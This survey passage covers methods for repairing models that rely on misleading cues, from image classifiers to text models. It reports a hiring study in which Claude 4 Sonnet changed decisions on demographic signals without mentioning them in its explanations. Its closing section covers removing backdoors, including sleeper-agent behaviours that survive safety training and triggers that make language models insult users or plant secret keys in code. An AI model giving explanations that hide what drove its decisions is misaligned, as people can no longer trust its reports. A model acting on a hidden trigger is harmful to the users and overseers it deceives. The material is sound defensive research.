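A developer may have only one example of the fault, too few for a balanced set. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) presents a repair designed for this situation. Like the later method ROME, the repair treats a layer as a lookup table.

One of their tests concerned vehicles on snowy roads, which an ImageNet classifier called VGG16 often failed to recognise. They took a photograph of a police van and replaced the road with snow. At each position i, j in the altered region they recorded two things. The key k\* is the activation that enters the chosen layer when the image shows snow, and the value v\* is the activation that leaves it when the image shows the original road. They then changed the layer's weights so that snow produces the output for road:

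minimise Σ ‖v\*ᵢⱼ − f(k\*ᵢⱼ; W′)‖, with W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

Here f is the layer, d is the main direction among the snow keys, and C has the same role as in ROME. The method never uses the label "police van".

Santurkar and colleagues also fine-tuned either the same layer or that layer and all later ones on the same image. The edit lowered the error rate on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, but neither form of fine-tuning did. The edit did little damage to the model's legitimate uses of snow. On 246 ordinary test images that contained snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer images classified correctly.

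The researchers also tested a purer case of a misleading cue. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, labels various household objects "iPod" if they have a note with that word stuck to them. An edit that made CLIP treat the written word as a blank area corrected every such error in the test. Fine-tuning the later layers corrected many of them, but only with certain settings, and it harmed the model in other ways. Some fine-tuned models associated the word "iPod" with the object in the training image, and some got worse at recognising real iPods.

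A larger test used artificial changes such as wooden wheels on cars. With only three examples from one class, the edits often reduced errors on other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning repaired the class it trained on but usually caused more errors than it fixed on the others.

Part of that advantage came from the baseline's limited training data. Its training images all had the same label, so it could reduce its error by learning that wooden wheels mean "car". Examples from several classes would have made this shortcut less useful. Still, the result is relevant wherever varied examples are hard to get. The method used little interpretability, since the researchers chose the layer by trying several on a validation set.

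Panigrahi, Manzuk and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Data-Efficient Fossil Segmentation via Model Editing*, applied the method to a scientific problem with few labelled examples. They wanted to build a 3D model of archaeocyathids, extinct reef-building sponges, by outlining them in photographs of a rock ground down slice by slice. Labelling one image takes about two hours, and a full stack has more than 3,000 images. They had ten labelled images and fine-tuned a Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines objects, on six of them.

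The network often mistook another fossil, calcimicrobe, for archaeocyathids. When the researchers painted everything except the archaeocyathids the colour of red mud, the network's outlines improved. So they edited the network to process an ordinary image as if its background were mud, using one training image per edit.

The best edit raised precision (the share of outlined pixels that belong to the fossil) from 0.86 to 0.91, but recall (the share of the fossil that the outline covers) fell from 0.75 to 0.63. Panigrahi and colleagues accepted the lower recall because stray pixels distort measurements of the reef. They did not test whether a stricter cut-off for counting a pixel as fossil would have achieved the same precision with a smaller loss of recall, and they chose the best of six edits using the same four images on which they scored it. They also did not compare the edit with further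 fine-tuning, which they had already judged inadequate with so few labels. A second edit, meant to make the network treat all archaeocyathids as having a porous texture, improved nothing, although painting that texture into the images had helped.

### Suppressing the cue as a direction

Another family of repairs, called ClArC (Class Artifact Compensation), represents the cue as a direction in the activations. The developer collects images with the cue and images without it, and computes

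h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

where a(x) is the activation for image x, t is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if not, and bars mark averages. Many researchers instead fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups and use its weights as the direction. Dreyer and colleagues found that this works less well, because the direction that best separates two noisy groups is often not the one in which the cue shifts the activations. On planted cues, where they could measure the true average shift, the formula above gave a cosine similarity of over 90% with it, compared with less than 60% for the fitted classifiers.

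The simplest repair in the family, P-ClArC, acts while the model runs. With v as the direction scaled to unit length and z̄ as the average activation of images without the cue, it replaces each activation a by

a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − z̄)

This is ordinary projection, except that it sets the component along v to its normal value instead of zero. A-ClArC instead adds the cue to every image's activations during fine-tuning, so that the cue no longer predicts anything.

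RR-ClArC, the method that Dreyer and colleagues introduced, uses the direction to guide training. It adds a penalty to the usual classification error:

L = L_class + λ(∇ₐf̃(a(x)) · h)²

Here f̃ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇ₐf̃ lists how much the output changes with each activation, so its dot product with h measures how much the output would change if the image contained slightly more of the cue. With gradient (2, −1) and h = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16 before multiplying by λ. Training can remove the penalty by changing the gradient to (1.76, −1.32), which is at right angles to h.

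The layers up to the chosen one must stay frozen, or the cue's direction would change during training. Dreyer and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer, which leaves little more than the final layer to train in a network such as ResNet-18. RR-ClArC is therefore similar to last-layer retraining, except that it uses a penalty instead of balanced data.

They tested it on four image sets. In skin lesions, hand X-rays (for estimating a child's bone age) and ImageNet they planted a cue in one class: a pattern hidden in the pixel values, extra brightness and a timestamp. In CelebA they used the natural collar cue. These are the accuracies for ResNet-18, first on images without the cue and then on images with it:

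| Method | Skin lesions | Bone age | ImageNet | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.8% / 56.8% | 75.1% / 46.3% | 66.7% / 52.9% | 96.8% / 58.3% |
| Penalty on marked pixels | 78.7% / 61.1% | 74.5% / 47.9% | 66.4% / 59.1% | 95.5% / 74.7% |
| P-ClArC | 60.8% / 59.9% | 75.0% / 70.7% | 67.0% / 61.7% | 96.5% / 64.4% |
| A-ClArC | 77.1% / 65.0% | 74.8% / 57.4% | 65.0% / 63.3% | 96.1% / 62.9% |
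| RR-ClArC | 78.5% / 71.2% | 71.1% / 74.2% | 66.5% / 64.0% | 95.8% / 75.3% |

Across these sets and two other networks, VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, RR-ClArC matched or beat every other method compared on images with the cue. It lowered accuracy on clean images by up to 5.5 points. P-ClArC was far riskier and cut EfficientNet's accuracy on clean skin lesions from 84.2% to 19.7%. RR-ClArC can also confine the penalty to one class. When Dreyer and colleagues applied it only to the tench, the fish whose photographs carried the timestamp, the network could still recognise digital clocks. P-ClArC and A-ClArC made the network worse at recognising such classes.

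The comparison did not include last-layer retraining or any other fine-tuning on corrective examples. Such examples would have been easy to make for the planted cues, since the program that added timestamps to one class could have added them to the others.

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, tried to limit the damage to legitimate features by suppressing the cue only when necessary. If a horse classifier relies on the hurdles in showjumping photographs, suppressing hurdles also weakens stripes, which the model needs for zebras. Their version first runs the model normally. In its strictest form it applies P-ClArC only if the model predicts a class linked to the cue and a detector finds the cue in the image. On skin lesions with three natural cues (plasters, pen marks and light reflections) the strict form gave these accuracies:

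| Network | Test images | No repair | Always suppressed | Suppressed reactively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | without cue | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-18 | with cue | 80.4% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| VGG-16 | without cue | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| VGG-16 | with cue | 78.6% | 76.8% | 83.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | without cue | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | with cue | 83.9% | 60.7% | 58.9% |

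The reactive rule prevented nearly all the damage to clean images, but it did not consistently repair the fault. Accuracy on images with the cue rose in VGG-16, stayed level in another network and fell 25 points in the third. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 56 images with a cue, so VGG-16's gain would amount to three images. In a harder test, with a reflection added to every image, VGG-16 scored 20.1% without repair, 27.4% with the strict reactive rule and 56.8% with constant suppression. The reactive rule did worse than constant suppression because it often failed to trigger.

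SAEs are another way to find a direction. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) used SAE features to choose which last-layer weights to scale, but tested this mainly on suppressing whole classes, where an adapted version of ROME did about as well.

### Switching off attention heads in CLIP

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) presents a repair that needs only a description of the cue, whereas the repairs discussed so far need at least one example of it. The paper studies open, transformer-based versions of CLIP, which classifies an image by turning it into a vector and picking the caption whose vector is most similar. The image vector is a sum of contributions from individual heads and layers, and most of what matters for classification comes from the attention heads in the last four layers.

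Because these contributions lie in the same space as the captions, text can describe them. For each head, an algorithm called TextSpan searches about 3,500 descriptions for the ones that account for most of the variation in the head's output. One head's list begins with a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, so it seems to deal with shapes. Others list places. Gandelsman and colleagues read the lists, marked the heads concerned with location, and replaced their contributions with averages. No training was involved. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds changed as follows:

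| Heads replaced | ViT-B/16 (smallest) | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Ten random heads, best of five tries | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |

Random heads, used as a control, account for 10 of the 25 points gained in ViT-L/14 and more than half of the gain in ViT-B/16, though taking the best of five tries inflates their effect. The largest model improved little. As a side effect, accuracy on waterbirds over water fell by only one point in ViT-L/14, but by 7.5 points in the largest model, from 69.8% to 62.3%.

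The study had no training baseline, but Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, supplied several. They also replaced the reading of head descriptions with a calculation. It takes birds on the wrong background and compares the heads that drive CLIP's answers when it gets them wrong with those that do so when it gets them right. Heads that matter more in the errors carry the cue, and the method averages them out. Heads that matter more in the correct answers carry the bird, and the method strengthens them along directions derived from descriptions of the two kinds of bird. For ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds they report:

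| Method | Trains weights? | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | no | 44.5% | 72.3% |
| Location heads found by TextSpan | no | 61.8% | 78.5% |
| Heads found by contrast | no | 74.6% | 84.1% |
| Ordinary classifier on CLIP's output | yes | 62.5% | 86.3% |
| JTT | yes | 81.6% | 90.9% |
| Contrastive adapters | yes | 83.7% | 89.3% |
| JTT plus heads found by contrast | yes | 89.6% | 92.6% |

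Editing alone did worse than JTT, a training method designed for the problem, in all but the smallest model, where it scored slightly higher (73.3% against 72.3%). Combining the two did best in all three sizes, and applying the same changes to random heads worked poorly, so locating the heads does seem to help. But some of the gain may come from the background labels, which JTT ordinarily uses only to choose its settings, whereas the edit uses them to find the heads. Yeo and colleagues did not test last-layer retraining, which would use the same labels directly.

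### What each repair needs, and the ranking in 2026

The choice between these methods depends largely on the available data:

| Repair | Images needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a rule | one or a few, each with and without the cue | none for the class |
| P-ClArC, constant or reactive | some with the cue, some without | presence of the cue |
| RR-ClArC | the same, plus training data | presence of the cue, and class |
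| Ablating heads by description | none | none, but someone must know the cue and read the descriptions |
| Ablating heads by contrast | mismatched images that the model gets right and wrong | class, and the cue or the model's guess at it |
| Last-layer retraining | equal numbers of every combination of class and cue | class and cue |

Last-layer retraining requires the most labelling per image. If a cue has only appeared with one class, the developer also has to find or make images with the missing combinations of cue and class. The guided methods are most attractive in that situation, because they need only pictures with and without the cue to find its direction.

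Last-layer retraining is still the strongest baseline when balanced data is available. None of the guided repairs above reached its 92.9% on Waterbirds, but they started from different networks, so the margin is uncertain. Papers such as *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) and *SAGE* (2026) still compare new methods with it. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists it at 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. Those lower figures are for a variant that reuses training images, which Kirichenko and colleagues had already found to work less well than held-out images. Guided repair may still do better when there are very few clean examples. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports a marked improvement on Waterbirds from ten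 cleaned images.

The ranking is less settled for medical images. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that last-layer retraining on medical data could improve performance on the worst group but left the model susceptible to the misleading cue. RR-ClArC did well on skin lesions and hand X-rays, but it was compared with weaker methods, and the cues were planted.

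In medical datasets, nobody may know what the misleading cue is before repair begins. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) includes tests on CheXpert, a set of more than 200,000 chest X-rays that specifies no misleading cue, so a developer could not group the images by cue to balance them. Interpretability could help by finding the cue and leaving the repair to ordinary training. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) proposes finding cues without labels by splitting a network's activations into concepts and using gradients to pick out the biased ones. Its tests used Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits, where researchers already knew the cues.

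## Gender and race cues in text models

Last-layer retraining needs examples in which the cue and the class disagree, such as landbirds photographed over water. When a developer has none, the training labels fit the misleading cue exactly as well as the real task. Researchers have set up this situation in text, with a person's gender as the cue.

### When gender predicts every label

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They then tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

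The researchers ran each biography through Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and averaged the activations at its second-to-last layer over all tokens. A linear classifier then used this average to choose between the two professions. Training changed only the linear classifier.

On the balanced set, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time. The same answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, counting "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". These figures imply that it classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses correctly, but only about a quarter of female professors and male nurses.

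More training on the same biographies gives no reason to expect an improvement. Suppose the classifier computes

score = a·p + b·g

where p is +1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor, g is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and a positive score means "nurse". In the training data p always equals g, so the score is (a + b)·p and the error L depends only on the sum a + b. The slopes are therefore identical:

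∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂b

Every training step adds the same amount to a and b, so if a starts at 0.2 and b at 0.8, a − b stays at −0.6 however long training lasts. The score for a male nurse is a − b, so the model keeps classifying him as a professor. Training on ten times as many biographies of the same kind would not change this. Real cues are messier, and training may strengthen one faster than the other, but nothing in the labels makes it favour the right one.

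A few male nurses in the training data would solve the problem, because the model's error on them depends on a − b. Without them, the developer needs another source for the missing information. In the toy model, she could set g to zero, which would reduce the score to a·p. Training on the same data, which was useless before, would then strengthen the right cue.

### Letting a person read the features

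This is roughly what SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) does. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the vectors passed between layers throughout Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions. They then searched for the few features that drove the classifier's answers.

The causal effect of a feature is the change in the classifier's error when the feature's activation f is set to zero:

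effect = m(x with f = 0) − m(x), where m = −log P(correct label)

Measuring this separately for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated it from the slope of the error:

effect ≈ −f · ∂m/∂f

If a feature has activation 2 and slope −0.3, ablating it should raise the error by about 0.6, which means the classifier relies on it. One backward pass gives the slopes for all features. The straight-line estimate was too low in some early parts of the model, so the method averaged the slope at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

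This left 67 features. For each one, a person looked at the passages that activated it most and at the words whose probability changed most when it was ablated. One feature fired on female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words like "husband" and "née", so the person marked it for removal. They kept another that fired on "RN" and "nurse". The person marked 55 features as irrelevant to the task, and the researchers set them to zero. As an optional last step, the researchers retrained the linear classifier on the original, one-sided data.

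The person used extra unlabelled text but never saw a labelled male nurse or female professor. Nobody had to know beforehand that gender was the cue, but somebody had to recognise it on seeing the features. Recognising it would have been hard with neurons. Human raters gave the SAE features in this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for neurons, and the team abandoned its plan to run SHIFT on neurons by hand.

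### SHIFT against its baselines

The team later repeated the experiment on Google's larger Gemma-2-2B, where the person marked 43 of 46 features for removal. These are the results on the balanced set, where the ideal figure for gender is 50% (chance).

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
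| No repair | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
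| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

Ablating random features had no effect, so the choice of features matters. Ablating neurons worked badly, even when the researchers used the balanced labels to find the neurons most responsible for guessing gender. In Gemma, this reduced performance on the worst-performing group because the same neurons also helped to identify the profession. Ablating the features the person chose worked about as well as ablating features chosen with the balanced labels.

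In Pythia, SHIFT alone closes 76% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between the original classifier and one trained on balanced data. In Gemma, where the ablation also damaged useful information, it closes only 42%. Retraining the classifier after ablation raises these figures to 96% and nearly 100%. Retraining uses the same data that originally made the classifier rely on gender, but it does no harm this time because the gender features have been ablated. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a later method for controlling what a model learns from its training data, also ablates before training.

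SHIFT's most serious competitor is concept bottleneck probing, which gives the linear classifier only a biography's similarity to each of 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". In Gemma, concept bottleneck probing beat SHIFT by a wide margin before retraining and trailed it by only six points on the worst group afterwards. It needs no SAE, but a developer can write the keyword list only if she can describe the task in a few words, which is easy when the task is telling nurses from professors.

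The bottom row shows that SHIFT did not outperform training on balanced data. It replaced the missing data with a person's judgement of a few dozen features, which is an advantage only when balanced examples can't be collected.

### Deleting the words instead

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tests a much simpler repair. It removes pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the one-sided training data and trains a linear classifier on the remaining text. Using activations from an early layer of Pythia-70M, the classifier reached 93.7% accuracy on the balanced set and 89.2% on the worst group, almost the same as SHIFT with retraining. At the later layer used in SHIFT's test, word deletion reached only 86.5%, so its success depends partly on the choice of layer. Still, trying several layers is much less work than training SAEs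 for all of them.

The post also explains why deletion works. Ten of the 55 ablated features came from the SAE on the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer processes them. These features can reflect little besides which token is present. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% overall accuracy and 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% for all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% on the worst group. Much of SHIFT's effect therefore came from hiding particular words. With a different language model, a classifier that used only the embeddings scored 92.7% after word deletion, so the task hardly requires a language model.

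SHIFT still has one advantage over the script because it can expose a cue that nobody has noticed, whereas a developer must know about a cue to delete the words for it. But if SHIFT succeeded here because it amounted to deleting words, it might also fail where deletion fails, for example when the cue is a matter of tone. The 45 deeper features did remove a good part of the bias on their own, which is weak evidence that SHIFT can do more than delete words. The post suggests harder tests, such as improving a deception detector or removing a reward model's bias toward flattery.

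### From repair to benchmark

SHIFT is slow to repeat because a person has to interpret the features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) automated it in *SAEBench* as one of eight measures of SAE quality, called spurious correlation removal. The test uses four pairs of professions with gender as the cue, and four pairs of Amazon product categories with the reviewer's sentiment as the cue. For each pair, a program trains one classifier on one-sided data and a second to predict the cue. It then finds the n SAE features that contribute most to the second classifier and sets them to zero in the first. The score is recovery, measured against a classifier trained directly on the intended concept.

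Automating the choice of features removes SHIFT's main advantage, which is that it doesn't need data in which gender and profession vary separately. Training a classifier to detect gender and not profession requires such data, and a developer who has comparable data for her own task could train on it directly.

Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, did best in the usual range of sparsity. For most other designs, the score fell as the SAE grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000. The researchers suspect that larger SAEs split a concept such as gender into many narrow features, so ablating 20 of them removes less of the concept. If so, using a larger SAE could make this kind of repair harder. These results only compare SAEs with each other, though, and Karvonen and colleagues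 acknowledge that methods without SAEs do better on several of the benchmark's tasks.

The score itself is noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. When ten features were ablated, the average score was 0.174, and two SAEs' scores would have to differ by about 0.03 for a single run of each to tell them apart. With 500 features, the average was 0.351 and the required difference was 0.086.

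The audit also found that better SAEs can score lower, which is a worse problem than noise because averaging doesn't remove it. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so that each SAE's true quality could be calculated. With ten features ablated, the score rose with true quality (a rank correlation of +0.65), but 11 of the 35 SAEs scored higher than a perfect one made from the known features. With 500 features ablated, the correlation was −0.64. On real activations from Gemma, the 500-feature score also fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin advises against using the measure at all.

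The audit means that a high score for spurious correlation removal is poor evidence that an SAE will help repair a model. It concerns the benchmark, so it doesn't overturn the result for nurses and professors.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compared how well SAEs and plain linear probes detect concepts under three conditions that ought to favour SAEs: scarce data, wrong labels, and test data that differs from the training data. In all three, probes on SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression. Google DeepMind later got a similar result on harmful prompts. These studies tested detection rather than repair, but they suggest that a developer who already has labels for a cue should start with a simple linear direction.

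### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used simple directions of this kind on a problem closer to real use. They asked language models to decide whether candidates should get an interview, based on 111 real IT résumés. Copies of the same résumé differed only in the candidate's name, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups.

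Earlier studies had found that a prompt telling the model to ignore race and gender was enough to remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this in a simple setting, where the racial gap in four open models averaged less than 2 percentage points with four different anti-bias prompts. When they made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, the bias came back despite the anti-bias prompts. With a description of Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

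Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but it did not mention race or gender in any of its written explanations.

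To repair the open models, Karvonen and Marks computed a direction u for race at each layer from the difference between the average activations for Black-associated and white-associated inputs, dividing each entry by its standard deviation. They did the same for gender. Like P-ClArC in image classifiers, their edit sets the component along u to a chosen value instead of zero. They chose the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and an activation is (3, 1), so that its component along u is 2.6. If the two groups' averages have components of 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2 and the edit gives (2.64, 0.52). This is a much smaller change than projecting to zero, which gives (1.44, −1.08). Projecting to zero worked in Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

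The researchers applied the edit at every token and every layer while the model ran. They had computed the directions from short synthetic scenarios, so the résumés tested whether the edit transferred to a different kind of text. The edit brought the gap below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. When the résumés had no names but listed membership of an alumni network, the unedited models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. The edit mostly removed this preference too, even though the researchers had derived the race direction from explicit signals such as names. By contrast, another team's earlier attempt to erase race from two small models only roughly halved the bias and generalised poorly to new prompts.

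The side effects varied by model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B 0.5, Gemma-3 27B 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B 3.7. A company using Gemma-3 12B might not accept that loss, especially if it uses the same model for other work. In settings without bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

Karvonen and Marks compared their edit with prompts, not with fine-tuning, and they allow that targeted training might fix some of these biases. So the study shows that a guided repair beat prompting, a weak black-box method, in a setting where prompting had looked sufficient. A script that removes names from résumés would also deal with the simplest version of the fault, but it would leave in the colleges, which can also be cues.

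### Why prompting won elsewhere

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering language models, seems to support the opposite conclusion. According to its full title, even simple baselines outperform SAEs. The benchmark tests whether a method can make a model bring a chosen concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. One of the prompt templates asks for a response with elements related to the concept, if possible without copying words from the concept's definition. A method can steer the model by prompting, by fine-tuning, or by adding a direction to the activations.

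Prompting and fine-tuning both steered models better than SAE features did. So did a direction computed as the difference between two averages, which needs labelled examples but no SAE.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They built a supervised pipeline to select and label SAE features, which brought SAE steering close to the benchmark's LoRA baseline but not above it. This suggests that the SAEs already contained usable directions and that the poor results came largely from picking or describing the wrong ones. The paper also reports that very sparse SAEs may not be necessary for good steering. However, because the pipeline needs supervision, it gives up some of the appeal of SAEs, which can find concepts without labels.

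The hiring study and *AxBench* conflict less than they seem to, because the hiring study used no SAEs. Its race and gender directions are differences between averages, similar to the simple baseline that beat SAE features in *AxBench*. Both results support using directions computed from labelled examples rather than directions found without them. Neither shows whether interpretability beats prompting in general.

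The prompted task is also much easier in one study than in the other. A model told to write about bridges only has to mention them, and anyone can see whether it has complied. A model told to disregard race has to stop doing something that doesn't appear in its written reasoning, in every context a recruiter might supply. A direction works well for removing a difference between candidates, because moving them all to the same point along u doesn't require the model to produce anything new. Adding a direction to produce fluent text on a topic is harder, since too small a push has no effect and too large a push can spoil the text.

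Whether fine-tuning would work as well as the edit for hiring remains an open question. Unlike the developer whose data contains only male professors and female nurses, an employer can make corrective data at almost no cost by swapping the names on a résumé and training the model to give both versions the same answer. This might work as well as the edit when race is signaled by names. Testing the model on résumés that signal race through college affiliations would then show whether it had stopped using race or had only learned to ignore names.

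## Removing backdoors

A backdoor is a misleading cue that someone has added to a model on purpose. An attacker who can tamper with the training data adds examples that pair a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in a prompt, with the output the attacker wants. The model then behaves normally until the trigger appears. Ordinary test data doesn't contain the trigger, so a backdoor is harder to notice than an accidental cue such as an image background or a gendered pronoun. People who download a model or pay someone else to train it are the most exposed, because they seldom see the training data.

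Researchers judge a repair by two numbers. One is accuracy on clean inputs, and the other is

attack success rate = triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output / all triggered inputs

When researchers measure a classifier's attack success rate, they leave out inputs that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, because even a model without a backdoor would assign those inputs to that class. They also need to measure accuracy on clean inputs, since a ten-class classifier that guesses at random has an attack success rate of only about 10%.

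### What further training removes

Fine-tuning on clean data, the obvious repair, can fail to remove a backdoor. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) explain why in *Fine-Pruning*. In the backdoored networks they studied, some neurons were active only when the trigger was present. Suppose such a neuron computes max(0, s), where s is −2 on every clean photograph and 3 when the person wears the sunglasses that act as the trigger. On clean photographs, a tiny change to the neuron's weights leaves its output at 0, so the slope of the error with respect to those weights is zero and fine-tuning doesn't change them. The weights that carry the neuron's output to the next layer don't change either, because the slope for them is proportional to that output, which is 0.

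Their repair, fine-pruning, removes the silent neurons first. The developer runs clean data through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deletes neurons from the quietest upwards until clean accuracy starts to suffer. Fine-tuning then restores the lost accuracy. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger. These were the attack success rates on three systems:

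| System | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The traffic-sign figure is high partly because any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. Fine-pruning also worked against an attack designed to withstand pruning, with attack success rates of 0%, 0% and 36.6%.

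The silent-neuron account must be incomplete, since fine-tuning alone removed the face backdoor. The method also doesn't pinpoint the fault, because pruning had to delete between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer before the attack stopped working. Fine-pruning relies on a general finding about where backdoors tend to be, much as last-layer retraining relies on a general finding about misleading cues.

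The best-known result for language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted hidden behaviours and then tried to train them away. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the behaviours could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests while the backdoor still worked.

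Later work suggests that how well fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends heavily on whether the training data contains the trigger. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. When the trigger appeared, the model insulted the user, refused a harmless request, or inserted a secret key into code. Fine-tuning on clean instructions left the average attack success rate at 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. The results varied so widely between attacks that fine-tuning must have removed some backdoors and left others almost intact.

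Kim and colleagues also tried overwrite fine-tuning, which adds the trigger to ordinary prompts and trains the model to answer as if the trigger weren't there. This cut the attack success rate to 1% or less for the insult and refusal backdoors in both models, but the code backdoors still worked 84% to 91.5% of the time. Since the training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the models may have learned to ignore the trigger in conversation but not in code.

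### Ranking neurons by their share of the blame

Several repair methods for image classifiers try to find the neurons responsible for a fault and change only those. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (2022) introduced CARE, which estimates each neuron's causal effect on the fault and then searches for better weights. In the paper's tests, CARE lowered attack success from over 98% to below 1%. *Interpretability Based Neural Network Repair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced INNER, which uses probes to measure how much each neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour, traces the fault's path through the network, and optimises the neurons on that path. Other repair methods improved when they reused the neurons INNER had found, which suggests that the localisation is useful even without INNER's own optimisation step.

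Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe SHARPEN in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*. The method ranks layers and neurons by Shapley value, which in game theory is a player's share of the team's winnings. Suppose neuron A alone raises the score for the attacker's class by 0.2, neuron B alone raises it by 0.4, and the two together raise it by 1.0. A contributes 0.2 if we add it first and 0.6 if we add it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. B's is 0.6, and the two values sum to 1.0.

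Calculating this exactly for a large network would take far too long, so SHARPEN uses an approximation called Deep SHAP, which needs one backward pass. The suspicion score of neuron j is

C(j) = |φ_j(backdoored model) − φ_j(clean model)|

where φ_j is the neuron's approximate Shapley value on the same triggered image. SHARPEN picks the most suspicious layers, then the most suspicious neurons within them, and adjusts the weights of those neurons with an evolutionary search. The search tries many random changes, keeps the better ones, and concentrates on similar changes in the next round.

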